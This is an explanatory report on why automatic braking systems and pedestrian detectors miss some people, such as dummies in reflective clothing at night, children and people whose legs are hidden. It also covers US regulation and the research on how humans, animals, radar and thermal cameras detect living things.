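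Headlights explain part of the difficulty at night. In an earlier round of night tests on 2022 models, IIHS's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* found that most cars with its middle rating avoided a crossing dummy at 12 and 25 mph on high beams but struggled on low beams.

### Dummies in reflective clothing

Kidd and Spivey (2025), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, tested three 2023 SUVs for IIHS. Each SUV approached a crosswalk at 25 mph at night while an adult dummy crossed from the near or far side. The researchers ran tests with no street lighting, at 10 lux, and at 20 lux, the level US federal guidance recommends at crosswalks. They dressed the dummy in black, in white, in black with a reflective running jacket, or in black with 3 cm wide reflective strips on the limbs and major joints.

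The strips follow research on human drivers, who quickly recognise a person from the movement of a few bright points on the joints.

| Dummy's clothing and the lighting | Honda CR-V | Mazda CX-5 | Subaru Forester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, no street lighting, low beams | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| Black, no street lighting, high beams | 40% | 68% | 100% |
| Reflective jacket, low beams, any street lighting | 0% | 53–62% | 100% |
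| Reflective strips, low beams, any street lighting | 0% | 0% | 100%, except in one run |

*Average reduction in speed before reaching the dummy; 100% means no collision.*

The cars hit the dummy in 59% of 167 runs. The Honda hit it in 84% of its runs, the Mazda in 88% and the Subaru in 2%, a single run. Even in that run, with strips and 10 lux of lighting, the Subaru slowed by more than 80%, according to Carrier Management (2025).

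The study isolates recognition better than AAA's tests do, because the dummy's path and the car's speed stayed the same while the clothing changed. With 20 lux of street lighting, the Mazda cut its speed by 84% for a dummy in plain black. When the researchers added strips, it did not slow at all. Its brakes and planning software could obviously handle the situation, so the strips must have affected whether its system recognised a hazard. (The study did not have access to the software's logs, so it cannot show whether the Mazda gave the dummy a wrong label or never detected it.)

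### Why strips that help drivers can defeat a camera

Retroreflective material sends light back towards its source, so at night a strip looks very bright from behind the headlights while black cloth next to it stays dark. The camera may record only a few short, separate bright bars. A driver sees the bars move together like limbs, but a detector trained on photographs of complete bodies may find no head, shoulders or legs to match.

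Kidd and Spivey suggest that the systems may have registered a "segmented form" instead of a complete human one. Kidd told Carrier Management that the moving strips "probably confounded their sensors", but nobody outside the carmakers can check this.

Segmentation can't be the whole explanation, either. The running jacket is one continuous reflective garment, yet the Honda also failed to respond to the dummy wearing it, even under street lighting in which the car responded to plain black clothes. The same jacket seems to have helped the Mazda, which slowed by 53% for it on an unlit road and by only 30% for black clothes. A bright torso above dark legs may distort the human outline enough to prevent one system from recognizing it but not another. Software that flags unfamiliar objects might still react to such a figure, while a detector limited to known objects may report nothing.

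Road workers wear reflective strips on fluorescent cloth, which might keep the outline of the body visible. Kidd and Spivey left that question open in January 2025, and AAA partly answered it that October by testing an ANSI Class 3 outfit, the type that road crews and emergency workers commonly wear. The clothing did no harm by day, but at night its effect ranged from better avoidance to complete loss of detection, depending on the car.

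A road worker cannot tell which kind of car is approaching. Still, these results are not a reason to wear black. Reflective clothing helps human drivers see the wearer, and the Honda on low beams did not slow for a dummy in black on an unlit road either.

The Subaru's results suggest that the problem can be solved with equipment already on sale, but the study tested only one Subaru and did not identify the cause of the difference. Kidd and Spivey also warn that using a standard test dummy may encourage carmakers to design for that dummy. They recommend that testing organisations vary the dummy's clothing.

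### What FMVSS 127 will require

US law does not yet require automatic braking for pedestrians on new cars, although most already have some form of automatic emergency braking. Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) No. 127, which NHTSA issued in May 2024, will require it on nearly all new passenger cars and light trucks. According to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026), a car must detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness and brake automatically for them at up to 45 mph. For a vehicle ahead, it must brake at up to 90 mph and avoid contact at up to 62 mph. NHTSA estimated that the standard would save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year.

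Carmakers asked NHTSA to reconsider the standard. In November 2024 the agency left it largely unchanged, but clarified the rules for warnings and corrected an error in a test where an obstruction initially hides the pedestrian, according to the Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). The main industry group sued in January 2025, and the court has put the case on hold while the government reviews the standard.

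The current deadline is 1 September 2029. On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving it to 1 September 2031, and moving the deadline for small manufacturers and companies that finish or alter vehicles from 2030 to 2032. The public has 60 days from the proposal's formal publication to comment. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* cites as a reason preliminary tests in which 2025 models had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The agency's administrator said the technology "has not progressed as much as expected".

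AAA's figures are consistent with this. AAA tested at 25 mph, and a car needs more than three times the distance to brake from 45 mph, since (45 ÷ 25)² ≈ 3.2. A system that only just stops in AAA's test would therefore have to detect the same pedestrian from much further away at 45 mph, and at night the camera cannot see as far.

NHTSA is also asking for data on false alarms and on the danger of unexpected braking. Uber faced this trade-off in Tempe, and it now applies to the entire new-car market. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) reports that a safety group, Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, calls the delay unnecessary. The group also finds it confounding that the government is speeding up the approval of driverless cars, which rely on automatic braking too.

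NHTSA (2025) delayed adding pedestrian braking to its new-car ratings by a year, from model year 2026 to 2027, so buyers will also have to wait longer for official comparisons.

### Children in street photographs

*Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023), the largest audit by age, tested eight published detectors on 8,311 photographs from cameras on vehicles in Europe and the United States. Four detect many kinds of object, and the other four detect only pedestrians. Two people independently labelled each pedestrian as an adult or a child, and a third settled disagreements. Only pedestrians at least 50 pixels tall with little or nothing in front of them were labelled, and these should be the easiest to detect.

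A detection counted if the area shared by the detector's box and the hand-drawn box was more than half the total area the two boxes covered. The miss rate is the share of pedestrians with no such detection. A detector that draws a box around only a child's head and chest may therefore be scored as missing the child, although a car might well brake for that box.

All eight detectors missed a larger share of children than of adults. The average gap was 19.67 percentage points in the first preprint and 20.14 points in the revised paper, retitled *Bias Behind the Wheel*. In the revised results, the detector with the lowest miss rate for children missed 26% of them and about 5% of adults, while the worst missed 61% of children and 44% of adults.

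The photographs contain only 591 children and more than 19,500 adults, so the researchers repeated the comparison with as few as a fifth of the adults. The gap hardly changed. This rules out the mix of people in the test photographs as the cause, but a shortage of children in the photographs used to train the detectors could still explain the gap.

Li and colleagues think the main cause is size. Children take up less of the image, and the pedestrians that detectors miss tend to look small in the image, whatever their age. If they are right, the gap is partly due to detectors finding children later than adults. A child 1.1 metres tall looks as tall at 20 metres as a 1.75-metre adult does at 32 metres, so a detector that needs a certain number of pixels will find the child when the car is closer. A late detection is less serious than a missed one if the car is slow enough to stop in time, but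 at high speed the delay can determine whether the car hits the child.

In the preprint, the four pedestrian-only detectors missed a larger share of both children and adults at night. They missed between 44% and 57% of children by day and between 69% and 93% at night. For adults, the figures were 27% to 35% by day and 50% to 73% at night. The night figures for children are based on only 71 children, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the miss rate for children rose at night for every detector.

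### The skin-tone result that almost disappeared

The preprint's title came from a second finding, that the detectors missed 38.58% of darker-skinned pedestrians and 31.05% of lighter-skinned ones, a gap of 7.52 percentage points. In the revised paper, the gap is 0.44 percentage points.

| Average gap in miss rates | First preprint | Revised paper |
|---|---|---|
| Children and adults | 19.67 points | 20.14 points |
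| Darker and lighter skin | 7.52 points | 0.44 points |

The preprint's larger figure came mostly from two of its eight detectors, YOLOX and RetinaNet, which had gaps of 30.71 and 28.03 points. The average gap across the other six was about a quarter of a point. YOLOX and RetinaNet also had the same miss rate for darker-skinned pedestrians, 38.78%, which would be an odd coincidence for two different detectors. In the revised paper, YOLOX misses 3.47% of darker-skinned pedestrians when it is not raining.

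The results for children suggest the same conclusion. The miss rates of the four pedestrian-only detectors are identical in both versions, but those of the four general detectors differ, so the authors seem to have changed how they ran or scored the general detectors. An error in the first version most likely explains the original gap, though this is an inference from the numbers.

The claim that self-driving cars fail to see darker-skinned pedestrians, which people still cite, comes from *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, 2019). The researchers trained several detectors and compared their average precision for lighter-skinned and darker-skinned pedestrians. Average precision is a combined score that falls when a detector misses people, raises false alarms or draws its boxes inaccurately. It was consistently 4 to 10 points lower for darker-skinned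 pedestrians, and neither the time of day nor objects blocking the view explained the difference.

The main test set used by Wilson and colleagues had 387 lighter-skinned and 100 darker-skinned pedestrians. They calculated that the score for the darker-skinned group was accurate only to within 17 points, and that confirming a true gap of 5 points would take about 12,000 people in one group and 4,000 in the other. They argued that the pattern was still unlikely to be due to chance because it recurred across models, training settings and a larger set of images. However, the detectors had been trained on that larger set.

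The two studies are also not fully independent. Li and colleagues took their skin-tone labels from the driving dataset that Wilson used, and their counts, 2,724 lighter-skinned and 789 darker-skinned people, match those of Wilson's training set. A second study of the same labelled people cannot confirm that the pattern holds elsewhere.

The revised result doesn't prove that detectors treat both groups equally, either. With 789 people in the smaller group, chance alone could shift the measured gap for a single detector by roughly 2 to 4 points. A real gap of 2 points could therefore easily go unnoticed, though one of 30 points would be unmistakable. Finding out whether a particular car has a problem would require testing that car's software, both by day and at night.

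### Wheelchairs, postures and loads

Li and colleagues had no labels for disability because annotators often cannot judge it reliably from vehicle camera images. Most driving datasets have only broad categories such as "pedestrian" and "cyclist", so an auditor cannot pick out wheelchair users from the labels.

*PMMA* (2026), a dataset named after Polytechnique Montréal, attempts to fill the gap. It has more than 28,000 labelled images, with nine categories for pedestrians with mobility aids such as wheelchairs, walkers and canes. *PMMA* tests seven detectors and three trackers on these images. The scores cannot be compared with Li's miss rates for children because the scenes and cameras differ. Any difference in miss rates between wheelchair users and other pedestrians is therefore much less certain than the difference between children and adults.

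With finer categories, a person's label can also change between frames in more ways. This is a risk in software that discards an object's history whenever its label changes, as Uber's did.

*Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) compared the miss rates of several pedestrian detectors according to how people stood and which joints were visible. Hiding any joint significantly raised the miss rate. Miss rates were highest when something hid the lower body, typically a parked vehicle that left only the head and chest in view. They were also higher for people who had their legs together or were side-on to the camera.

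These postures are common near traffic. Someone waiting at a kerb often stands with legs together, and someone crossing the road is side-on to an approaching car. The audit did not test people carrying or pushing things, but a pram, shopping trolley or large box can hide the legs just as a parked car does, so the same weakness probably applies to them.

Audits such as Li's include few people who are lying on the road or crouching, because they exclude anyone who appears too short in the image. Suppose a standing adult, 1.75 metres tall, appears 50 pixels tall from 60 metres away. Height in the image is inversely proportional to distance, so a person lying across the road, about 0.3 metres high, reaches the 50-pixel minimum only at 60 × 0.3 ÷ 1.75 ≈ 10 metres. A car at 25 mph covers that distance in less than a second. The audit would exclude that person for almost the whole approach, so its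 miss rate would not show how often detectors miss someone who has fallen in the road.

### One photograph and one encounter

A car's camera takes many frames as the car approaches a pedestrian, and one detection may be enough to start a response. A miss rate of 20% per image therefore does not mean that the car overlooks one pedestrian in five. The share it overlooks depends on whether the system misses the same people in frame after frame.

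Suppose a detector misses 20% of the pedestrians in each image, and a car's camera records ten frames a second. A pedestrian in view for two seconds would appear in 20 frames. If misses were independent from frame to frame, the chance of missing that person in all 20 would be 0.2²⁰, or about one in 100 trillion.

Successive frames are not independent, however. The same woman is wearing the same coat against the same dark hedge in all 20, and whatever hid her from the detector in the first frame is probably still there in the second. At the other extreme, the detector would miss the same fifth of pedestrians in every frame and never miss the others. Its miss rate would then be 20% per encounter as well as per image.

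Now suppose that one pedestrian in ten is hard to detect, and that the detector misses these people in 90% of frames. To keep the overall miss rate at 20%, it must miss everyone else in about 12% of frames. The probability that it misses a hard-to-detect pedestrian in all 20 frames is 0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%, so about 1.2% of all encounters end without a detection, nearly all of them involving pedestrians who are hard to detect.

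Many systems also require repeated detections before they react, to avoid braking for a momentary false detection. If this system requires three in a row, it fails to react in about 10% of encounters, because it almost never detects a pedestrian who is hard to spot three times in a row.

| How the misses are distributed | No detection in 20 frames | Never three detections in a row |
|---|---|---|
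| Independently, frame by frame | Practically never | 0.1% |
| One pedestrian in ten is hard to detect | 1.2% | 10% |
| The same people missed in every frame | 20% | 20% |

The detector would get the same score on a set of photographs in every row. The numbers are invented, but the track tests suggest that real errors cluster. The Honda in the IIHS study did not slow in any run with the jacket or the strips, regardless of the street lighting or which side the dummy came from, even though its camera captured many frames in each run.

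The number of runs in that study also shows that repeating a condition mostly repeated the result. The researchers generally stopped after two runs if a car had clearly responded in both or clearly failed to respond in both, and otherwise made a third. Two runs in each of 26 conditions would make 52, and the cars needed only 53, 55 and 59. Ten more runs with the Honda and the strips would therefore probably have produced ten more collisions.

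An audit could measure this directly by using video and reporting the longest gap in detection for each person, or the distance at which the detector first found them. It could then compare how much time a car would have to brake for children and for adults, or for wheelchair users and for people on foot.

### From the test to the road

Pedestrian braking prevents real crashes. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) cites earlier IIHS research showing that cars with the systems have a 27% lower rate of pedestrian crashes. Kidd and Spivey add that there was no such benefit on unlit roads at night, where the risk of a pedestrian dying is highest. Both track tests and crash records show that the systems do worse in the dark, which is good evidence that this weakness matters outside the test.

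No one could have predicted the 27% success rate from tests with dummies. On the road, a driver is usually watching too, and brakes for most of the pedestrians the car's software misses. The system makes a difference only when the driver fails, which often happens in the same conditions in which the camera fails. A driverless car has no driver to brake when the software misses someone, but it may also carry lidar, which supplies its own light. Li's results come from single camera images, so they do not show how often the complete system would miss the same child.

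A group's miss rate also does not show how much of the total harm falls on it. In Li's revised results, the detectors missed about 44% of children and 24% of adults, but children made up only 3% of the labelled pedestrians and so accounted for about 5% of those missed. The danger to each child may be nearly double even though most of the people missed are adults. The proportions would be very different on a street outside a school. The Cruise documents described in press reports show how little data a company can have on small children.

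Photographs are also a biased sample of dangerous moments. Li and colleagues left out pedestrians with much of their body hidden, because nobody could reliably label their age. The audit therefore leaves out a child about to step out from behind a parked van, and would include her only once she was in the road.

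## How people, animals and machines detect living things

A detector trained on photographs identifies people by their shape. People use shape too, but they can also recognise a living thing by its movement when they cannot make out its shape. Animacy detection is psychologists' term for the ability to tell living, self-moving things from inanimate ones. A machine that also used movement might detect some of the people whom a classifier mislabels, such as a woman pushing a bicycle.

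### Moving shapes that look alive

In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944), Heider and Simmel showed 34 students a film, about two and a half minutes long, in which cardboard cut-outs of a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc moved around a rectangle with a side that opened like a door. The students watched the film twice and then wrote down what had happened. Thirty-three described the shapes as living beings, usually people but in two cases birds. Nineteen told a connected story, typically about two men fighting over a woman. The one student who described the film in geometric terms still called the large triangle "he" near the end.

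Another 36 students were told to treat the shapes as people, and 35 of them called the large triangle aggressive or something similar. A third group of 44 watched the film backwards, and all but two still described human actions. However, they had been asked what kind of person each shape was, so only the first group shows what viewers do unprompted.

Heider and Simmel's film is the best-known evidence that people over-detect life, since nothing in it was alive. It doesn't show how often people make this mistake with ordinary objects, because Heider and Simmel staged a fight and a chase and showed no comparison film of aimless movement. *Attributing Social Meaning to Animated Shapes* reports that many later researchers kept using the same film. For that paper, psychologists made 32 new videos to test whether other plots have the same effect.

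In 2000 Tremoulet and Feldman reduced the display to one small shape crossing an empty background. Halfway across, it changed speed and direction once. Viewers rated it as more alive the more it sped up and the more sharply it turned. *Speed and direction changes induce the perception of animacy in 7-month-old infants* reviews this work and reports that the impression was especially strong if the shape also turned to point along its new path.

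The usual explanation for why a moving object can look alive is that it seems to move by itself. A ball on a flat floor does not speed up without a push, so a viewer who sees it speed up with no push assumes it has an inner source of energy, an idea that *Perceiving animacy from kinematics* traces back to Aristotle. The object's surroundings can cancel this impression. Later experiments in *The influence of spatial context and the role of intentionality*, by Tremoulet and Feldman, varied what lay near the moving object's path, starting with a single stationary dot. When a moving dot changes course just as it reaches a stationary rectangle, viewers tend to see a collision rather than a deliberate turn, even if the dot leaves at an angle that no real bounce would produce.

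Most of these studies asked viewers for an impression, which cannot be right or wrong. *The Psychophysics of Chasing* (Gao, Newman and Scholl, 2009) set a task with a correct answer. Viewers watched several moving discs and said whether one, the "wolf", was chasing another, the "sheep". The researchers varied how far the wolf's heading could stray from a straight line towards the sheep. Viewers detected direct pursuit easily but did much worse as the wolf strayed further, although it was still closing in. In another version, viewers steered the sheep themselves, and a wolf that approached indirectly could catch them because they did not notice the chase.

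An object can also look more alive without being easier to detect. In *Implied object direction from eye location enhances animacy ratings*, Kawabe (2025) found that viewers rated a moving shape as looking more alive when eyes drawn on it suggested its direction, but the eyes did not help them detect a chase. This matters for safety because a driver or machine first has to notice the person.

Other animals respond to some of the same cues. Kawabe mentions earlier work in which a dot moving along an irregular path triggered hunting behaviour in medaka, a small fish. *Perception of animate motion in dogs* describes an experiment by Völter and Huber in which dogs watched a video of an object falling from a person's hand, then the same video in reverse, so that the object seemed to rise by itself. The dogs' pupils changed size when the object seemed to rise but not when it fell. Looking time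 was less informative, differing in only one of the comparisons.

A machine can measure changes of speed and direction from an object's track alone, without a label, but these cues can miss people. *When shapes are more than shapes*, a review of this research, reports that an object that keeps going in the same direction usually gives no impression of life. Elaine Herzberg was crossing the road in Tempe at a steady walking pace, and her track alone would have looked much like that of a rolling trolley. Movement cues can also miss a person who falls or is thrown, because viewers see downward movement as less alive than upward movement, according to *Life is in motion (through a chick's eye)*. The woman whom the Nissan threw into the path of a Cruise robotaxi was not moving under her own power.

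### A body made of a few lights

A person walking steadily still moves her arms and legs. In *Visual perception of biological motion and a model for its analysis*, Johansson (1973) introduced a way to study this movement without showing the body. He attached small lights to actors' joints and filmed them moving in the dark. Bach explains in *Biological Motion*, an online demonstration, that the dots do not seem to form a recognisable figure until they start to move, when a vivid human figure appears. Reflective strips rely on this effect in human drivers, but the strips in Kidd and Spivey's track test helped none of the three cars.

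Such a film contains two sorts of information. The dots move together as a body would, and each dot also has its own path, such as the repeated lift and fall of a foot. To separate the two, researchers scramble the dots, moving each one to a random place while keeping its path, so that the dots no longer form a body.

Troje and Westhoff (2006), in *The Inversion Effect in Biological Motion Perception*, used this method with walking people and animals. Viewers judged which way each figure was walking when it was shown normally, upside down or scrambled. Upside-down figures confused them because the feet were inverted. Scientific American reports that viewers answered accurately if an upside-down figure had feet the right way up, and did worse if only the feet were upside down. Troje suggested that the visual system may contain a "life detector" tuned to the movement of feet.

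Troje's laboratory later ran experiments using only fragments of a foot's path, and traced the effect of turning the figure upside down to the foot's vertical acceleration (BioMotionLab, *The inversion effect in biological motion*). Gravity may explain why orientation matters so much. A walker lifts each foot against gravity and lets it fall, so the same path upside down shows a foot that falls upwards. Thurman and Lu (2013) found that scrambled walkers looked more or less alive depending on whether their movement fitted gravity and the layout of a body, which suggests that viewers do not rely on isolated dots alone.

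Troje and his colleague Chang hid figures of walking humans, cats and pigeons among randomly moving dots. They asked viewers to judge the figures' direction and, separately, to rate how alive they looked on a six-point scale. Scrambled figures still looked alive when they were upright, even if viewers saw them for only 200 milliseconds, the time a car at 25 mph takes to travel about 2.2 metres. Figures whose direction was easier to judge also got higher ratings, which suggests that both judgements use the same local movements.

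This cue is probably the most useful one people have for detecting pedestrians, because it works quickly and doesn't require a complete outline. *Life Detection From Biological Motion*, a 2023 review, describes it as part of a general system that signals the presence of other people and animals. But the viewers in these experiments watched bright dots on a screen and knew they had to judge them, whereas a driver first has to find a pair of feet in a crowded scene.

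The feet must also be visible and moving. A parked car can hide them, and a wheelchair user's feet do not step. The audit of postures in the previous section found that photographic detectors missed people most often when something hid the lower body. Foot movement would therefore often be unavailable as a second cue when those detectors were most likely to miss someone.

### Whether people notice a person who is still

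A person standing still or lying on the ground gives none of these movement cues. Some research suggests that people pay special attention to living things, even motionless ones.

In *Category-specific attention for animals reflects ancestral priorities, not expertise*, New, Cosmides and Tooby (2007) showed students two versions of a photograph in turn, each for a quarter of a second, with an equally brief blank screen in between. In two-thirds of the trials, one object differed between the versions, for instance by being missing from one or facing the other way. The blank screen hides the flicker that would normally draw the eye, so people can overlook even large changes for several seconds.

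In the first two experiments, students detected 89% of changes to people and animals but only 66% of changes to plants, buildings, tools and other objects. They also detected the changes to people and animals one to two seconds faster. Familiarity with moving things did not explain the difference. In a later experiment, 38 students detected about 91% of changes to people and animals but only 64% of changes to vehicles, although they had spent years watching traffic.

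That experiment also compared people and animals photographed in motion with others in still poses. Students detected 91% of the changes in each group, taking an average of 2.66 seconds for both. If the advantage is real, it does not depend on movement or the suggestion of movement.

This advantage seems to depend on recognition, however. When New and colleagues turned the photographs upside down or blurred them, viewers no longer detected changes to people and animals faster than changes to other objects. In the blurred photographs, students detected only 45% of changes to people and animals, against 57% for other objects. Drivers may therefore give no special attention to a pedestrian blurred by a wet windscreen.

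Several researchers replicated the advantage, but mostly with the same photographs. In *The Change Detection Advantage for Animals*, Hagen and Laeng (2016) suspected that the backgrounds caused it, because each category had its own set. An animal in an open field is easier to find than a stapler on a cluttered desk, regardless of whether people's attention is tuned to animals.

Hagen and Laeng built artificial scenes with about ten animals and ten man-made objects in each. One group of volunteers searched for changes in the original scenes. For a second group, they replaced each changing animal with an object of similar size and contrast, and each changing object with an animal, and kept everything else the same. After exclusions, they had results from 271 people.

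| Average time to detect the change | Animal | Man-made object |
|---|---|---|
| Original scenes | 3.18 s | 3.40 s |
| Same scenes, animals and objects swapped | 3.35 s | 3.07 s |

The advantage depended on the scenes, because places that had made animals easy to find made objects easy to find too. Hagen and Laeng then made similar replacements in the photographs from the 2007 study, such as putting a pram in place of a dog in a back street. Animals had the usual advantage in the original photographs, but objects were easier to find after the replacements. In a third experiment, animals kept their advantage when the photographs were turned upside down or blurred, which is the opposite of what New and colleagues had found. This is a serious problem for the original explanation, because blurring was meant to show that the advantage came from recognising the animals.

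Their swaps involved animals, so they do not directly test whether people notice other people more readily than objects. Other studies also suggest that the effect for animals is small or inconsistent. *Chasing Animals With Split Attention* tested how well people track moving pictures, and any advantage for animals was considerably smaller than the original work had assumed. In *Animals Do Not Induce or Reduce Attentional Blinking*, participants reported animals more accurately in a rapid stream of images, but seeing an animal did not change how well they noticed the next picture. In a search experiment in *Animate monitoring is not uniform*, people found mammals faster than other animals, but found the other animals no faster than objects, so fur and four legs may have mattered more than being alive.

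People can tell whether a scene contains a person, an animal or a vehicle after seeing it for tens of milliseconds, according to *Animate Categories Show Higher Cross-Duration Representational Selectivity in Ventral Occipitotemporal Cortex* (2026). But they recognise a motionless person by appearance, as a photographic detector does. The experiments give little support to the idea that people have a separate sense for motionless bodies that a machine could copy.

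### Looking like an animal and being alive

Things that look like animals are usually alive, so most photographs cannot show whether a brain or a neural network is responding to how a thing looks or to whether it is alive. In *The Ventral Visual Pathway Represents Animal Appearance over Animacy*, Bracci, Ritchie and colleagues (2019) separated the two with 27 pictures in nine sets of three. One set contained a cow, a mug and a cow-shaped mug, which looks like an animal but is not alive.

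The researchers used three methods to measure how similarly people and neural networks responded to each pair of pictures. Volunteers arranged the pictures on a screen, placing similar ones close together. They also viewed the pictures in a brain scanner, which recorded the pattern of activity in the part of the visual system that processes objects. The researchers then ran the pictures through two neural networks, VGG-19 and GoogLeNet, that others had trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories.

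They then compared each set of similarities with two ideal groupings. One put the cow-shaped mug with the other objects because it is not alive, and the other put it with the animals because it looks like one. A correlation of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means no relation.

| | Grouped by being alive | Grouped by looking like an animal |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers' arrangements | 0.66 | 0.41 |
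| VGG-19 | 0.73 | −0.04 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.55 | −0.01 |

In the brain scans, by contrast, activity in the object area matched what a thing looked like better than whether it was alive. The activity for the cow-shaped mug was more like that for a cow than that for an ordinary mug, even while the 16 volunteers included in the analysis were answering "does this image depict a living animal?" The front part of the area distinguished only slightly between real animals and lookalikes.

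The timing of brain responses fits this result. In *The representational dynamics of the animal appearance bias in human visual cortex*, Chen, Leys and colleagues (2023) recorded electrical activity from the scalp, which shows timing more precisely than a scanner. The first response to a lookalike such as the mug resembled the response to an animal, even though people know that it is a mug. Signals that reflected what the object really was came later and were weaker.

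The pictures were all still photographs, and the networks had been trained to recognise categories such as kinds of dog and kinds of cup, not to judge whether a thing was alive. They could therefore recognise a mug with a cow's face by its glaze and handle, so the results don't show that they detect life better than the brain does. *Disentangling five dimensions of animacy in human brain and behaviour* separates being alive from four other properties that animals share: looking like an animal, being able to move, having goals and being unpredictable. A machine that must avoid hitting people needs to distinguish a sleeping child from a stuffed toy, but a photograph may not show which one is alive.

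Training can change how a network groups lookalikes, which are objects that resemble animals. In *A computational deep learning investigation of animacy perception in the human brain*, Duyck, Costantino and colleagues (2024) retrained the last two layers of AlexNet, an older image network, on two groups of pictures. When they put lookalikes in the same group as animals, the network's similarities came to match a grouping by appearance more closely (from 0.07 to 0.57) and a grouping of lookalikes with other objects less closely (from 0.60 to 0.16).

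Duyck and colleagues trained another version of the network to separate animals from objects without showing it any lookalikes, and it still grouped lookalikes with objects. So did a version trained on faces and bodies. They also tried networks that relied more on shape, had feedback connections or included language in their training, but none grouped lookalikes with animals as people tend to. They suggest that people learn this bias from years of experience with toys and pictures that represent animals.

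An engineer who wants a machine to treat a mannequin or a person in a mascot costume as a possible pedestrian should probably include such examples in training, rather than expect the network to learn this from ordinary photographs of people. This advice is extrapolated from 99 test pictures and a network that no carmaker would use today.

The brain's response to lookalikes is also evidence of over-detection, and it is less artificial than the 1944 film. Chen and colleagues point to everyday examples, such as people who see animals in clouds and faces in rock formations or on a pizza. These false alarms are usually harmless. Whether a machine should over-detect in the same way is a question for decision theory, because it depends on how bad each kind of error is.

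### Robots that look for living movement

Engineers have tried some of these movement cues in machines. In the early 2000s Cog, a humanoid robot built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, picked out objects by colour and movement, tracked them over time and classified each path as animate or inanimate. The method resembles Tremoulet and Feldman's experiment with a single moving shape and shares its weakness, because it can miss anyone who keeps still or moves steadily.

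Vignolo, Noceti and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Biological Motion for Human–Robot Interaction*, used a different regularity. When people draw or gesture, their hands slow down in tight curves. The speed v is roughly

v = K × r^(1/3)

where r is the radius of the curve and K is a constant for that movement. Researchers call this the two-thirds power law, after an equivalent formula for the angular speed. A hand that moves at 40 centimetres per second around a curve with a radius of 16 centimetres should slow to about 20 where the radius is 2 centimetres, because the cube root of 8 is 2. A toy train with a steady motor keeps the same speed around both curves.

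The software runs on iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot. It measures how each patch of the camera image moves from one frame to the next and calculates the speed and curvature of that movement. A trained classifier uses these values to label the movement as biological or non-biological, and the robot turns its gaze towards regions labelled biological. The software does not need to recognise a hand or a face, so it can respond to a person when only a moving forearm is visible.

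The law has exceptions in both directions. A straight path has no curve to measure. A person who is standing still, or whose limbs cover only a few pixels, gives the classifier nothing to work with. Some lifeless objects also obey the law exactly. Suppose a lamp on a cable swings in an ellipse with half-widths a and b, so that its position at time t is (a cos ωt, b sin ωt), where ω sets how fast it swings. The radius of curvature of that path is v³ ÷ (abω³), which rearranges to

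v = ω × (ab)^(1/3) × r^(1/3)

This is the power law with K = ω(ab)^(1/3). A classifier that relied only on this law would classify the lamp as alive, and it could raise many false alarms in a factory full of hanging cables and swinging loads. Success in telling gestures from the movement of toys near a robot is also weak evidence that a classifier would recognise pedestrians at 60 metres.

### Radar that picks up steps and breathing

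Radar can measure limb movement more directly than a camera. A reflection from something approaching returns at a slightly higher frequency, and the shift is 2v ÷ λ, where v is the approach speed and λ is the wavelength. A typical car radar works at about 77 gigahertz, a wavelength of 3.9 millimetres. A body approaching at an ordinary walking pace of 1.4 metres per second shifts the reflection by about 720 hertz.

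The feet produce other shifts. A walker's foot is on the ground for about 60% of each stride, so it covers the full stride in the remaining 40%. Its average speed while swinging is therefore 1.4 ÷ 0.4 = 3.5 metres per second, which gives a shift of about 1,800 hertz. A pedestrian reflects a spread of frequencies that widens and narrows with each step, while a rolling box gives a single narrow line. Engineers call the pedestrian's pattern a micro-Doppler signature, and a classifier can learn to recognise it in fog or darkness.

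The signature is weakest for pedestrians crossing the road, whom it is most important for a car to detect. Radar measures only movement towards or away from it, and they are moving mostly sideways. When someone walks at 10 degrees from exactly sideways, the shifts in this example fall to about 125 hertz for the body and 310 hertz for the feet, so the spread between them is less than a fifth as wide.

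Radar can detect a person who is not walking by their breathing. The chest moves a few millimetres with each breath, too slowly to produce a useful frequency shift, but the movement changes the point in the wave's cycle at which the reflection returns. At 60 gigahertz the wavelength is 5 millimetres, so a chest movement of 1 millimetre changes the round trip by 2 millimetres, or 40% of a cycle, which radar can measure easily.

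Breathing is one of the few signs of life in a person who is otherwise still, but it takes time to confirm. At 15 breaths a minute, one breath lasts four seconds, during which a car at 25 mph would travel about 45 metres. The car's own vibration would also hide a movement of a few millimetres. Breathing detection therefore suits a stationary sensor. Carmakers use it to detect a child left in a parked car, and makers of safety radar sell factories sensors that stop a machine from restarting while somebody is inside its fence.

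Metal blocks radar, so a radar sensor would have needed a clear view of the space under the forks to protect the man at the bottling plant. Fans and vibrating machinery can also look like breathing to the sensor, so it may keep a machine stopped when nobody is there.

### Cameras that see heat

Thermal cameras record the infrared radiation that warm surfaces give off. Skin at 33 °C radiates most strongly at a wavelength of about 9.5 micrometres, far beyond visible light, so the camera works without headlights and whatever the colour of a person's coat. It can show a person lying motionless on an unlit road. An ordinary camera may not distinguish that person from the asphalt, and detection based on movement would miss them.

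A thermal camera can distinguish a person from the background only if their temperatures differ. Radiated power rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature, so bare skin at 306 kelvin gives off about 58% more than a road at freezing point, 273 kelvin, if both surfaces radiate equally well. On a warm evening, asphalt that has been in the sun all day can be as warm as skin, which removes the contrast. In the afternoon the road may be much hotter, and a person then appears as a cool patch on a bright background. Thick clothing also reduces the contrast, because its outer surface is close to air temperature.

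A thermal camera cannot identify a person by heat alone, because engines, dogs and sunlit walls are also warm. The software still has to classify a shape, and it can make the same kinds of error as with an ordinary photograph. It also needs training pictures from both hot and cold days. Car windscreens block the wavelengths the camera detects, so the camera has to sit outside the glass, where dirt can cover it.

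### A saw that stops at the touch of skin

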